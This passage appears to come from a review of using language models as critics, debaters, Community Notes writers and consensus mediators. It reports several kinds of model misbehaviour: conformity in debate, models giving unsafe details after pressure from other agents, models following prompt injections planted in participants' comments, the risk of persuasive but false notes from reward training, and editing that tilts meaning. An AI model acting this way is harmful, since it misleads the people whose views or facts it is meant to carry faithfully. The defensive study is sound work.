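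People's errors overlapped less than the models' did. Kohli estimated that panels of ten people would have between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes on these datasets, about twice as many as the models. This comparison favours people, because the correct answer is whatever most of the same people said, so an error that most of them share isn't counted as a mistake. Kohli also simulated each human panel by drawing answers at random from the hundred available, and colleagues who spend a lot of time together may answer more alike than a random panel.

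### What panels still offer

Kohli acknowledges that earlier research found panels more reliable, but that research compared them with the average judge. Kohli's panel also beat the average, since the nine models were right about 67.5 per cent of the time on average on MNLI, 4.5 points less than the panel. Only someone who already has the correct answers can tell which model is best, so an employer with no way to test the models is better off with a panel than with a model picked at random. An employer with records of how staff reacted to earlier memos can use them to look for the best model.

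These results concern logic and plausibility, so we can only infer that they apply to a group's values. Kohli included one task closer to self-voting, in which the models chose the better of two chatbot answers, but it too had known right answers. On that task the panel had 1.99 effective votes and scored 92.7 per cent, against 95.5 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone. Nobody has measured how much models' mistakes overlap when they judge what parents or managers could accept. The test on comments about US regulations gives some reason for concern, since most models agreed least often with the same group, the labour unions.

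Overlap also harms critiques less than votes, because a fault that only one critic mentions can still reach the reviser. Suppose two critics each have a 40 per cent chance of mentioning the phone rota. If they are independent, at least one of them mentions it 64 per cent of the time. With a correlation of 0.391, the chance that both miss it rises from 0.36 to 0.36 + 0.391 × 0.4 × 0.6 ≈ 0.45, so at least one mentions it 55 per cent of the time, which is still 15 points more than one critic alone. This is consistent with CCSV, where pooling one model's repeated critiques helped more than voting on the revisions.

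### When critics read one another's answers

Letting critics communicate could help if one of them has information the others lack. It could also lead to conformity, in which a critic changes its judgement only because the others disagree.

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, separated the effect of discussion from the effect of another attempt. They gave difficult questions to ten copies of the same small model. In the debate condition, each copy saw the other nine copies' answers, confidence ratings and shortened explanations, then revised its own answer, twice. In the self-correction condition, each copy received the same instruction to revise but saw only its own previous answer. In both conditions, the copies then voted on a final answer, and the table shows how often it was right.

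| Questions | Model | One copy, one attempt | Ten copies, debate | Ten copies, self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic problems | Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6% | 58.8% | 61.0% |
| Arithmetic problems | Ministral-3-8B | 24.7% | 20.7% | 48.3% |
| Arithmetic problems | Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7% | 39.3% | 41.0% |
| Exam questions | Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3% | 60.7% | 66.7% |
| Exam questions | Ministral-3-8B | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% |
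| Exam questions | Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0% | 45.0% | 47.7% |

Debate scored higher than a single attempt in four of the six rows. But it scored lower than self-correction in all six, although the two gaps for Llama could be due to chance. It also used between two and three and a half times as many tokens, because every copy had to read the others' explanations.

In a third condition, the copies read explanations of unrelated problems, and they did better than copies in a real debate in five of the six cases. The unrelated explanations may have contained some useful arithmetic, but the relevant ones should have helped more.

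Discussion made the copies agree more without making them more accurate. On the exam questions, 90.1 per cent of the Qwen copies settled on the same answer after debate, compared with 81.7 per cent after self-correction, yet the debaters' accuracy was six percentage points lower. In those debates, copies gave the previous round's most common answer 85.5 per cent of the time, though this figure overstates conformity because some copies had good reason to adopt or keep that answer. Ministral's arithmetic results are clearer evidence of harm. Copies that had the right answer abandoned it 70 per cent of the time after reading the others, while copies with a wrong answer corrected it only 11 per cent of the time.

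Showing each Qwen instance only two of the others' answers reduced the copying slightly, but debate still never beat self-correction. The models were small and identical, and the software cut each explanation to about 140 tokens, so this tested debate under poor conditions. Debate among identical models is nevertheless a common design, because running one cheap model ten times is easy.

### Agreeable and stubborn debaters

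Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, tested larger models, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B, in groups of two or three. They looked at questions on which the debaters disagreed at first and at least one had the right answer. When two copies of Llama debated commonsense questions, they failed to agree on the right answer in 86 per cent of these cases. In some of those debates the copies still disagreed at the end, so not every failure was a case of conformity.

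Groups of three models did better than one on a broad test of knowledge. Two Qwens and one Llama scored 73.0 per cent, three Qwens 72.1 and Qwen alone 66.5, so replacing one Qwen with a Llama added only about one point. Yao and colleagues did not test a simple vote among three separate answers, which might have produced much of the gain without any debate. On the commonsense questions, the mixed group scored 85.9 per cent and Qwen alone 85.5.

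The researchers also varied how agreeable the debaters were, using eight system prompts that ranged from a "troublemaker" who thinks independently to a "peacemaker" who values harmony over accuracy. Groups of peacemakers generally did worst. Many of the best groups combined the two types, though the best pairing of Qwen and Llama on commonsense questions had two troublemakers. That pair scored 82.1 per cent, which was lower than Qwen alone. The researchers picked these best and worst groups from dozens of combinations after seeing the scores, which exaggerates the differences between them. Still, the results suggest that an employer shouldn't tell every critic to be constructive and seek agreement.

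Adding a judge to choose between the debaters' answers helped more than changing how agreeable the debaters were. A Qwen judge raised the Qwen–Llama pair's accuracy on commonsense questions from 81.0 to 86.5 per cent. Making the judge more or less agreeable had little effect.

Debate can improve models' accuracy overall even when they conform to one another. In the debates that Wang and colleagues used to decide when to pass a question to a person, three different models disagreed at first on 1,963 questions. They ended up unanimously agreeing on a wrong answer to 23.9 per cent of these, ranging from 12.1 per cent in mathematics to 34.8 per cent in law. Yet debate followed by a majority vote was more accurate overall than a single answer, self-reflection or a vote without debate. The 23.9 per cent shows that agreement reached through discussion can't serve as the test of whether an answer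 is ready. It doesn't measure harm caused by debate, because some of those questions would have been answered wrongly without any discussion.

### Losing the minority position

Questions with one right answer can't show what happens to critics who are supposed to hold different views. *Multi-Agent Debate for Explainable Trading* (Huang, Alrassan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that situation by giving agents different specialisms, such as the state of the economy, the value of individual companies or patterns in share prices. Each agent proposed how to divide money between shares and cash, criticised the other proposals and revised its own.

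Four agents debated over five rounds what share to hold in cash. Their proposals started at 10 to 50 per cent and ended at 55 to 61 per cent, higher than any of them had first proposed. The largest loss of variety came with the first revision, so later instructions to disagree came too late. The debate ran in only two market scenarios, which is too few to show that convergence lowered returns. Still, the critics of the memo could drift in a similar way. Cash is easy to defend against any objection, and so is a vague sentence about flexibility that leaves the phones unanswered.

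Huang and colleagues explain the value of variety with an identity that holds for any set of numerical estimates:

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the estimates

Suppose three critics estimate that parents would accept 1, 2 and 3 office days, and the truth is 2.5. The average estimate is 2, with a squared error of 0.25. The individual squared errors average about 0.92, which exceeds the error of the average estimate by the variance of the estimates, about 0.67. If discussion moves all three critics to 2, the variance falls to zero but the panel's error stays at 0.25. If it moves them all to the most confident critic's estimate of 1, the error rises to 2.25. Convergence is therefore harmful when the critics move toward a critic that is wrong, because the other estimates no longer offset its error.

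The researchers also tried to preserve disagreement between two agents. When the agents' proposals became too similar after a revision, the software told them to revise again, changing no more than 10 per cent of their original portfolio. Across 35 scenarios, this raised the Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, by 0.14. Gentler reminders to stay independent had no measurable effect. The gain almost disappeared when the researchers added a third agent, and it was one of many comparisons, so the experiment needs repeating. The employer could apply the same idea by saving each critic's first comments and passing them to the reviser unchanged, even if the critic later says something different.

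### Cultural norms: a case where debate helped

*The Cost of Consensus* gave identical models only one another's answers, whereas Ki, Rudinger and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment*, used different models and stated the relevant local norm in the prompt. Their test contains about 2,600 short stories about etiquette in 75 countries. The models had to say whether a character's behaviour followed the norm, broke it or did neither.

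The researchers tested all 21 possible pairs of seven open models, which were trained on different mixes of languages. The models in each pair answered separately, commented on each other's answers and then answered again. If they still disagreed, a larger model, Gemma-2-27B, read the debate and chose the final answer.

The final answers were more accurate than those of either model alone in 20 of the 21 pairs. They averaged 76.3 per cent, compared with about 67 for the single models. Some of this gain came from the judge, but in 19 pairs both debaters also gave more accurate answers than they had alone. In a second version, each model could choose to comment on the other's answer or reflect on its own. Both models improved in only 14 pairs, mainly because one of the seven, InternLM-2.5, often did much worse. The final answers in this version averaged 75.6 per cent.

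The final answers after debate also beat those of either model reflecting alone in 20 of the 21 pairs, but both debaters' own answers did so in only nine. Much of the advantage over self-reflection therefore came from the judge. With the norm in its prompt, the judge alone scored 79.2 per cent, which was higher than the average for the debates it judged. Anyone who can afford the larger model would usually get better answers by asking it directly.

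Debate slightly improved fairness between cultures. Ki and colleagues divided the accuracy for each group of countries by the accuracy for English-speaking countries, so 1 means equal accuracy. The average ratio rose from 0.960 for single models to 0.972 with debate. The judge, a larger model, scored 0.964 alone, so debate had a small advantage over it on this measure. The best pair, Gemma-2 and Aya-23, reached 0.994.

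Stating the norm in the prompt raised the seven models' average accuracy from about 49 to 67 per cent, roughly twice the gain from debate. The task tests only whether models can apply a norm that someone else has written down. The correct labels came from a guide to national customs, and no Egyptian or Korean readers judged whether the debated answers were better.

### Peer feedback and self-critique on safety

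In *RedDebate*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2025) compared peer feedback with self-critique on requests meant to provoke unsafe answers. They tested two groups of three models over three rounds and had another model, LlamaGuard, label each answer safe or unsafe. They checked a sample of its labels against people's judgements and found them reliable. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers on HarmBench, which contains direct requests for harmful help, and on CoSafe, where the requests are indirect and come up in conversation.

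| Method | HarmBench, group 1 | HarmBench, group 2 | CoSafe, group 1 | CoSafe, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 38.7 | 44.4 | 7.4 | 8.1 |
| Revising alone, without guidance | 32.9 | 37.0 | 7.0 | 7.9 |
| Debate between peers | 28.8 | 34.7 | 6.5 | 6.8 |
| Debate with a questioner | 21.0 | 28.9 | 4.5 | 5.8 |
| Revising alone, with written rules | 15.4 | 8.3 | 8.1 | 11.2 |
| Debate with a questioner and stored lessons | 15.2 | 6.4 | 3.1 | 3.4 |

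Peer debate produced safer answers than unguided revision in all four columns, while Bertalanič and Fortuna found the opposite for accuracy. Adding a questioner, a separate model that asked the debaters for evidence and pointed out gaps, made the answers safer still. Models may detect a harmful answer more easily when another model wrote it, and questions may prompt more change than another opinion does.

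The ranking changed when a model criticised itself under written rules like those of Constitutional AI. On HarmBench, this produced far fewer unsafe answers than any debate without stored lessons, but on CoSafe it did worse than no revision. Rules seem to work when the problem resembles one their writers anticipated, and peer critics may be more useful for other problems.

With the stored lessons, debate led in every column, but the lessons include information from outside the debate. After an unsafe answer, a feedback model used LlamaGuard's labels to write down what had gone wrong, and the debaters received relevant lessons in later debates. The comparison with self-critique therefore doesn't separate the benefit of having peers from the benefit of learning from an outside check.

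Asad and colleagues also argue that debate is better than putting the same effort into separate attempts. For the second group, the questioned debates had an unsafe rate of 28.9 per cent, while five separate attempts averaged 42.7 per cent. But making more attempts should not lower the average, because nobody selects the safer ones. If a perfect selector had chosen the safest of the five, the unsafe rate would have been 29.7 per cent, almost the same as for debate. Real selectors make mistakes, so debate may still have an advantage, though one much smaller than the gap between 28.9 and 42.7 per cent.

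Discussion also made some answers less safe. Two models in the first group, Llama and Phi, sometimes began with a brief, safe refusal and then gave unsafe details when other agents pressed them. This happened most often when one agent always attacked the answer and another always supported it, whatever its merits.

### When adding a critic does harm

Readers can usually spot a weak draft, but a weak critique can steer the next draft without anyone checking it. In *The Critic Can Hurt*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the damage in automated machine learning, where software searches for the best way to make predictions from a table of data. For each dataset, they prepared 96 possible set-ups and allowed eight trials. In each round, a model read the results so far, wrote an assessment and chose the next set-up to try. The software kept the best one found. The control chose set-ups at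 random.

With Llama-3.1-8B as the critic, the search did worse than random picking on seven of eight datasets. The typical loss was about 0.03 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but the worst was 0.245, a fall from 0.93 to 0.68. Newer or larger critics mostly caused smaller losses. Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed within 0.006 of random picking on all six datasets it was tested on. Size alone didn't prevent losses, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3 did worse than random picking on five of six datasets.

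Critics had little room to improve on random search in this test, because random search already came within 0.008 of the best available result. When Du and colleagues expanded the search to 250 set-ups and 20 rounds on three of the datasets, the harm from the 8B critic almost vanished. The model that wrote the assessment also chose the next trial, so the experiment can't separate the effects of bad criticism from those of bad choices based on it.

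To explain the losses, the researchers replaced some of a good search policy's choices with deliberate errors. Random errors did almost no harm, even when frequent, because a random choice is another trial, which the software discards if it scores badly. Errors that consistently led toward poor set-ups did a lot of harm because they used up trials that could have found something better.

Du and colleagues condense this into a condition that a critic must meet to be of any net benefit:

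q × (m − 1) > β

Here q is how often the critic gives good advice, m is how many random trials a piece of good advice is worth, and β is how often the critic steers the search in the wrong direction. For the critic to help, the extra progress from good advice has to outweigh the trials lost to systematically bad advice. Suppose 20 per cent of a critic's advice is good and worth three random trials, 30 per cent is misleading and worth none, and the other half is no better or worse than chance, so worth one. Ten rounds are then worth 2 × 3 + 3 × 0 + 5 × 1 = 11 random trials, so the critic helps a little. If the misleading share rises to 50 per cent and the good share stays the same, ten rounds are worth 2 × 3 + 5 × 0 + 3 × 1 = 9, and the employer would be better off without the critic.

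Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee a benefit, because the condition comes from an idealised model which assumes that the system scores every attempt and keeps the best. A memo loop usually has no such score. If each revision replaces the last, even random bad advice can do lasting damage. Du and colleagues tried filtering the advice by the results it produced. A simple filter reduced the average loss but did not protect every dataset.

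### Choosing critics for the memo

No experiment has varied all the relevant features one at a time. Compared with the failed debates between identical models, the cultural debates had a different task, a different number of agents and a stronger judge. These differences call for caution, but the more successful designs had a source of information that the writer of the draft lacked, such as a model with different training, a written norm or a label from an outside evaluator. Failures were more common where identical models exchanged opinions, or where nobody tested the advice before acting on it.

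For the home-working memo, that favours a small panel of different models that criticise the draft separately, each with real staff comments in its prompt. If the critics do discuss the draft, the employer should also have the same model revise it alone at the same cost, then send the staff both revised versions and the original.

The employer can also check whether a second or third critic is worth keeping. It could give each critic an old memo without the complaints staff later made about it, and record which of those complaints the critic predicts. Suppose staff made ten complaints and the first two critics predict the same four. The second critic then adds nothing, and a third that predicts only two others is more useful than the second.

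## How does model-written text fare with the public on a live platform?

In most of the tests so far, researchers recruited people to judge a model's text or scored it against known answers. On X, volunteers rate model-written Community Notes as part of the site's normal operation, and their ratings decide which notes the public sees.

Suppose a post shows a flooded street and claims that a dam burst this morning. A contributor, meaning a user who has joined the programme, proposes a note saying that the photo is from 2019, with a link to the original article. Other contributors rate the note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and can tick reasons for their choice. X's software displays the note if people who usually disagree with one another find it helpful. In practice, a note needs about ten ratings to be displayed and five to be rejected, according to *Community-Driven API and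 AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). Most notes reach neither outcome and stay in a queue marked "needs more ratings".

X began testing the system in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch and started showing notes under posts in November 2022. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since adopted similar programmes. Research that Miller and colleagues cite found that reposts of a misleading post fell by 46 per cent after a note appeared.

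### How models became note writers

X admitted the first AI note writer on 2 September 2025. Outside developers can connect a model that proposes notes, but only people can rate these notes, and the rating form labels them as AI-generated. The models select posts from lists that X compiles from users' requests for notes and other signs of doubt, such as replies asking X's chatbot, Grok, whether a post is true.

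A new AI writer first has to pass three checks on its 50 most recent practice notes. At least 95 per cent need working links, at least 98 per cent have to pass an abuse filter, and a model trained on past ratings has to predict that enough of them would do well. After that, X sets a daily limit based on the writer's record:

hit rate = (notes displayed − notes rejected) / notes counted

With 15 of 100 notes displayed and 5 rejected, the hit rate is 10 per cent, which allows 50 notes a day. At 20 per cent, the limit rises to 500.

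AI writers soon produced much of the Community Notes text that the public saw. In an early count published by Columbia Journalism Review, eight AI accounts wrote 5 to 10 per cent of visible notes each day. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, reported that eight AI contributors were writing 50.3 per cent of them by May 2026, and described the people behind these contributors as hobbyists and researchers. But DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, reports that X itself runs the six dominant AI writers. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, confirm that the company's Community Writer produced 52 per cent of displayed notes in June.

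On 42 per cent of the posts with a displayed note, no human had proposed one. Miller and colleagues take this to mean that contributors saw the AI note, found it helpful and saw no need to write another. It could equally mean that no human would have written a note for those posts anyway. In that case, the models extended coverage to more posts, but their notes did not outperform any human notes there.

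### The same posts, with notes by a model and by people

Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. One model, Grok-4-fast, searched for evidence, and another, GPT-5-mini, decided whether a post needed a note and wrote it. In the steering prompt, the researchers set the goal of writing notes that people with different viewpoints would find helpful, and in the search instructions they asked for sources from the left, centre and right.

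The model published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. People wrote 1,332 notes on about half of those posts. 42,521 contributors gave all these notes 108,169 ratings. The table divides the raters by estimated political leaning. The last column shows the model's advantage when "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0, after adjusting for differences between individual raters and notes.

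| Raters | Model's notes rated helpful | Human notes rated helpful | Model's adjusted advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 79.6% | 68.1% | 0.095 |
| Neutral | 89.6% | 76.8% | 0.098 |
| Right-leaning | 73.1% | 67.5% | 0.012 |

In their main analysis, Li and Bakker treat political leaning as a continuous number v, negative for the left and positive for the right. Their estimates give

model's advantage = 0.104 − 0.087v − 0.190v²

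At the centre, where v is 0, the advantage is 0.104, or about ten percentage points. It falls toward both extremes but faster on the right, to 0.013 at +0.5 compared with 0.100 at −0.5. It reaches zero at about −1.0 on the left and +0.55 on the right, and beyond those points the formula predicts that raters prefer the human notes.

Li and Bakker conclude that the model's notes get more positive ratings across the political spectrum. The simple percentages support this, but the adjusted advantage among right-leaning raters is close to zero. The simple percentages give a note with three ratings the same weight as one with three hundred, which may explain some of the difference between the two results.

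The reasons raters ticked suggest why the model did well. Raters were more likely to credit its notes with good sources (58.2 per cent compared with 51.2) and less likely to call them argumentative or biased (15.4 compared with 22.3). Its advantage was largest on health and conspiracy theories, where authoritative sources are easy to find. It had no clear advantage on AI-generated images and videos.

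These results partly compare ratings by different people, so Li and Bakker also recalculated the notes' scores using only contributors who had rated every note on a post. This left 13,721 ratings of 1,674 notes on 663 posts. The model's notes scored 0.21 on average and the human notes 0.18. Adjusting for differences between posts reduced the gap to 0.019, which is statistically significant but small. By these scores, 2.40 per cent of the model's notes and 1.89 per cent of the human notes would have been displayed, a difference that could be due to chance. Both percentages are low because discarding so many ratings left little evidence about each note.

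Direct comparisons were also close. When the same person rated a model's note and a human note on the same post, they gave both the same rating 71.0 per cent of the time. They preferred the model's note 15.8 per cent of the time and the human note 13.2 per cent. Raters may have found the second note they read less useful because they already knew the facts, and X's data doesn't show which note they read first.

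### Why the display rates point in opposite directions

Purnell (2026), in *AI Writers on Community Notes*, analysed seven months of X's public data for the R Street Institute, a US think tank that uses the results to argue against government regulation of content moderation. The study found that X displayed AI notes at more than twice the rate of human notes, whereas in Li and Bakker's data the human notes had the higher rate.

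| | Li and Bakker | R Street |
|---|---|---|
| Period | November 2025 to January 2026 | September 2025 to March 2026 |
| AI notes | 1,614 by one writer | 31,464 by 24 accounts |
| Human notes | 1,332, only on posts the AI writer chose | about 392,000, on any post |
| AI notes displayed | 13.07% | 18.0% |
| Human notes displayed | 18.02% | 8.9% |

The biggest difference is in which human notes were counted. Li and Bakker counted only those on posts that had already attracted enough requests to reach the AI writer. Many people had seen these posts and wanted a note, so notes on them could collect ratings more easily. R Street counted every human note, including those on obscure posts that few contributors would see. Of its human notes, 17.6 per cent describe the post as not misleading, which AI writers can't do. These notes can't explain much of the gap, because even if X displayed none of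 them, it would have displayed only about 10.8 per cent of the remaining human notes.

The AI writers differed too. Li and Bakker's writer had a lower display rate than the 24 accounts combined, but a higher one than R Street's human average and 84.7 per cent of human writers. The two studies therefore don't contradict each other.

Li and Bakker think the model trailed human writers on posts where both wrote notes mainly because its notes came later. People can write a note as soon as they see a post, while an AI writer has to wait for other users to flag the post. On those posts, people had written 66 per cent of their notes before the model's note appeared. The model's notes received a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the human notes, and X's formula gives lower scores to notes with few ratings.

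Two checks support this explanation. The first covers only notes with at least 30 ratings, of which X displayed 27.9 per cent of the model's and 27.0 per cent of the human ones. This check could mislead, because good notes may attract more ratings. The second compares notes written within an hour of each other on the same post. X displayed 21.6 per cent of the model's notes and 22.8 per cent of the human ones, but only 190 of the model's notes had such a match, so a modest difference in either direction remains possible. On equal terms, the model's notes seem about as likely to be displayed as human ones, a much weaker result than the doubling R Street reported.

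R Street also compares AI and human notes using only those that raters had approved or rejected. Of these, raters approved 88.8 per cent of the AI notes and 68.5 per cent of the human notes. The comparison leaves out notes with too few ratings and notes that X's software holds back because their support comes mainly from one political side. R Street estimates that X would display about 6,193 more AI notes if contributors rated the 7,040 that only needed more ratings. This assumes that the neglected notes are as good as the rated ones, but they may well be worse, because contributors can skip a note they find unhelpful.

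An AI writer's display rate also depends on which posts it attempts. In June 2026, X's Community Writer worked through much longer lists of posts and got a note displayed on only 7.9 to 10.5 per cent of the posts it wrote about, depending on the list. R Street's 18.0 per cent is therefore not a stable measure of how well models write.

Both studies found that AI notes often correct posts that don't need correcting. In R Street's study, raters said the note wasn't needed in 50.6 per cent of their "not helpful" ratings of AI notes, compared with 42.4 per cent for human notes. One AI note correctly said that a public figure was at a conference in Germany, but it missed the point of the post, which was about what people had discussed there.

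### Drafts that contributors help to revise

AI writers normally submit a finished note. In February 2026, X began testing Collaborative Notes, which work more like the critique-and-revision loops in earlier sections. When an experienced contributor requests a note, Grok writes a draft. Other contributors rate it and can suggest changes in their own words. The system reviews the suggestions and publishes a new version if it assesses the change as more than minor. It readily replaces a poorly rated draft, but needs a strong reason to change one that raters found helpful. The note locks after two weeks without a change.

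De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, studied all 19,146 versions of these notes that X had published by 5 May, on 10,600 posts. About 40 per cent of contributors' suggestions challenged a claim, and 21 per cent were about Community Notes policy, often objections that the post didn't need a note. The model acted on 37.7 per cent of criticisms of sources and 31.3 per cent of suggestions about wording, but only 1.2 per cent of personal value judgements and 4 per cent of objections to using AI at all. Contributors can therefore influence how the model writes a note much more easily than whether it writes one.

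Final versions of the notes scored significantly higher than first drafts, and notes with seven or more versions gained the most. Among 285 revisions that used at least one suggestion, the gain was about 0.085 larger when one of those suggestions challenged a claim. Gains tended to be smaller when suggestions came from politically extreme raters.

Chance could produce some of the improvement in these before-and-after comparisons. The system is more likely to revise a draft that happens to be rated by a few harsh raters, and the next version will probably score higher even if it is no better. De and colleagues also compare first drafts with the best-scoring version of each note, which has an advantage because its score is the highest of several uncertain ones. Only 40.9 per cent of the people who rated a first version came back to rate the second, so the raters changed as well as the text.

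How much contributors' suggestions affect Collaborative Notes is unknown, because nobody appears to have published a comparison with drafts that the model revised without them. The Habermas Machine experiments included a test of this kind, and X could run one by withholding suggestions from a random sample of drafts.

X showed the public only 1.8 per cent of Collaborative Notes, compared with 14.1 per cent of other AI notes and 9.0 per cent of human notes from the same period. A shortage of ratings is probably a large part of the reason. The median Collaborative Note had 5 raters across all its versions, about half the number that a single version needs for display, and each new version starts with no ratings. De and colleagues suggest carrying over some of the earlier ratings and notifying the people who gave them. The posts may also be harder to annotate, since 76.5 per cent of them had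 no other proposed notes.

An employer revising a memo could avoid part of this problem by asking the same staff to judge both versions. If different staff judged each one, the second memo might do better only because its judges were easier to please.

### Training a model on the raters' judgements

Developers can also use ratings to train the model that writes the notes. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method called reinforcement learning from community feedback. Developers would first train a reward model to predict how different types of contributor would rate a note. They would use these predictions to estimate the score X's formula would give the note, then fine-tune the writing model to produce notes with higher estimated scores.

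Training would therefore push the model toward notes that raters on both sides are likely to approve of. Fine-tuning on a small group's preferences, the more common method, could favour one side's notes if most of the group leaned toward that side.

Li and colleagues identify several risks in their proposal. A model trained to win approval may learn to write notes that are persuasive and apparently well sourced but wrong. It may also settle on a bland style that offends nobody. To counter blandness, they suggest rewarding notes that try a new approach as well as those with high predicted scores, but this would not address the risk of persuasive false notes.

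X already uses a version of Grok that it trained on what contributors previously found helpful, alongside an ordinary Grok model. Other models screen the drafts, including one that predicts whether raters will approve and another that compares the draft with 100 recent successes and 100 recent failures. On the longest list of posts, only 11.7 per cent of the posts with a draft had one that passed and was submitted. X's software then tracks the ratings and can delete a note after as few as three ratings if it predicts that the note will fail.

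In June 2026, this system wrote 41 per cent of proposed notes and 52 per cent of displayed ones while using 22 per cent of contributors' ratings, which is an efficient use of volunteers' time. But Miller and colleagues compare the whole system with other writers, and do not report whether the specially trained model writes better notes than the ordinary model. The training may have improved the notes, or the results may come from choosing promising posts and discarding weak drafts.

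### What the raters' approval covers

When people who usually disagree both call a note helpful, that is good evidence that it doesn't read as one side's argument, but weaker evidence that it is true. In Li and Bakker's study, raters with reservations about a note marked it as incorrect about equally often whether a model (24.0 per cent) or a person (22.6 per cent) had written it. The model's advantage came from sourcing and tone. Raters could have missed errors, and neither Li and Bakker nor R Street had experts check the notes' claims.

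Li and Bakker found that the model cited more reliable outlets than people did. Its sources averaged 3.48 out of 5 for factual reporting, compared with 3.21 for people's. But a note can misreport a reliable source. The most direct evidence on accuracy comes from a 2024 study that Miller and colleagues cite, which found that 97 per cent of the COVID-19 vaccine notes it examined were entirely accurate. That study came out before X admitted AI writers, and it covers a subject with unusually good sources.

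Lack of approval is an even weaker guide to a note's accuracy. During a dispute over vote counting in the Los Angeles mayoral election, officials and the Associated Press rejected claims of fraud. People and models both proposed notes, but none passed the rating process, DiResta reports. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports an October 2026 finding by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. NewsGuard found that Community Notes had failed to flag 93.1 per cent of the false claims it examined about the US midterm elections. This figure measures the whole system, including posts for which nobody may have proposed a note, but readers still can't infer that a post is true because it has no note.

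The raters are also volunteers who choose what to rate. Those who rated Collaborative Notes were more politically polarised than other raters, and 83.3 per cent of them had already earned the right to write notes. X's formula is based on agreement across the main division in past ratings, which is largely political. Left- and right-leaning raters might all approve of a note about wheelchair users that most wheelchair users find wrong or patronising. Their objections would count only if enough of them were contributors and rated that note. To find out what people who don't rate notes think, X would have to survey a random sample of everyone who saw the post.

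## Can the process be bent, and is agreement the right aim?

A group can approve a text that doesn't reflect what its members think. One member may have worded their input to manipulate the model, the model may have shifted everyone's words in one direction, or the search for agreement may have hidden a conflict that the group needed to face.

### Writing to sway the model

Staff who send comments to a model can also try to give it orders in them. A prompt injection is text that a model is given to read but follows as an instruction. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, tested this risk using opinions that British participants had written for the Habermas Machine experiments.

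Seven small models wrote joint statements, each based on the opinions of three to six people on a question such as whether Scotland should leave the UK. They then wrote each statement again after an injection for or against the proposal replaced one of the opinions. A classifier labelled each statement as agreeing with the proposal, disagreeing with it or taking no clear position. Gudiño-Rosero kept only the cases in which the original statement matched the group's majority, which left 35,521 pairs of statements on 62 questions.

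Statements were easiest to change when the group had no clear majority. When the original statement took no clear position, 79.2 per cent changed to agreement after an injection in favour, and 49.2 per cent changed to disagreement after one against. When the original took the opposite side to the injection, 58 per cent changed to agreement and 35.3 per cent to disagreement. Some models changed position more often than others, but all seven were more vulnerable when the original position was unclear. Text that resembled an instruction had more effect than emotional appeals or invented statistics, so the main weakness seems to be that models mistake a participant's words for their operator's.

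In nearly all the models, injections that matched the manifestos of right-wing unionist parties changed more statements than those that matched the manifestos of left-wing pro-independence parties. The manifestos cover different questions, which may explain part of the gap.

These figures probably overstate what the injected text achieved. If five people are split three to two, replacing one majority opinion with an honest opposing one would also change the result. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the injection from the effect of losing a real opinion.

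### What the defences achieved

Gudiño-Rosero added three defences, one after another, to Llama 3.1 8B. Without any of them, 57.9 per cent of the model's statements took the wrong position after an injection.

1. A second model looked for injections and deleted them. It caught more than 99 per cent and removed no genuine opinions, but the error rate fell only to 47.7 per cent.
2. Software replaced each remaining opinion with a label (for, against or unclear) and a short list of reasons. The rate fell to 41.6 per cent.
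3. Further training taught the model to count the labels and work out the majority before writing. The rate fell to 20.2 per cent.

The first step removed almost every injection but produced only a small gain. Nearly half the statements were still wrong, so most of the remaining errors must have had another cause. The model was bad at following a majority. Even without an attack, 63 per cent of its statements didn't match the majority's position.

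The full defence also had drawbacks. In discussions that nobody had attacked, it changed the statement's position about 15 per cent of the time. The summaries can lose nuance or include reasons that the participant never gave. The standard of success is also questionable, because a statement of common ground isn't meant to show which side won, and 56 per cent of the Habermas Machine's own statements fail by that standard. Training a mediator to follow the majority would also remove the extra influence that the machine's revisions gave to minorities.

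The test used the same five kinds of injection as the training material, and Gudiño-Rosero expects attackers to study any published detector and find ways to evade it. One proposal would limit the damage by writing statements in small groups first and combining them later, so that an attacker reaches only one group directly.

The experiment also left out the participants' votes and critiques. With these, participants would probably reject a memo that suddenly argued for one side, but a small shift in emphasis would be harder to notice.

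Ordinary exaggeration is harder to stop than an injection. Suppose the manager writes that clients will leave if nobody answers the phone after half past four, while knowing that few of them ring that late. A detector can't catch this, because the comment looks like any other opinion. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* acknowledges that people who use the Habermas Machine repeatedly may learn how to influence it. It suggests, among other things, designing the process to encourage truthful answers and choosing an aggregation rule that takes strategic behaviour into account. In this case, the employer could also check the phone records to see how many clients ring after half past four.

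### When the model tilts what people wrote

Even when everyone is sincere, the model can change the meaning of what they write. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) had nine models draft or polish social media posts on 13 contested subjects, using arguments and posts that people had written. They told the models to preserve the original meaning. Classifiers scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), and the researchers measured bias as the score after editing minus the score before. They used equal numbers of posts on each side, so a model that only made everyone sound more emphatic would have an average bias near zero.

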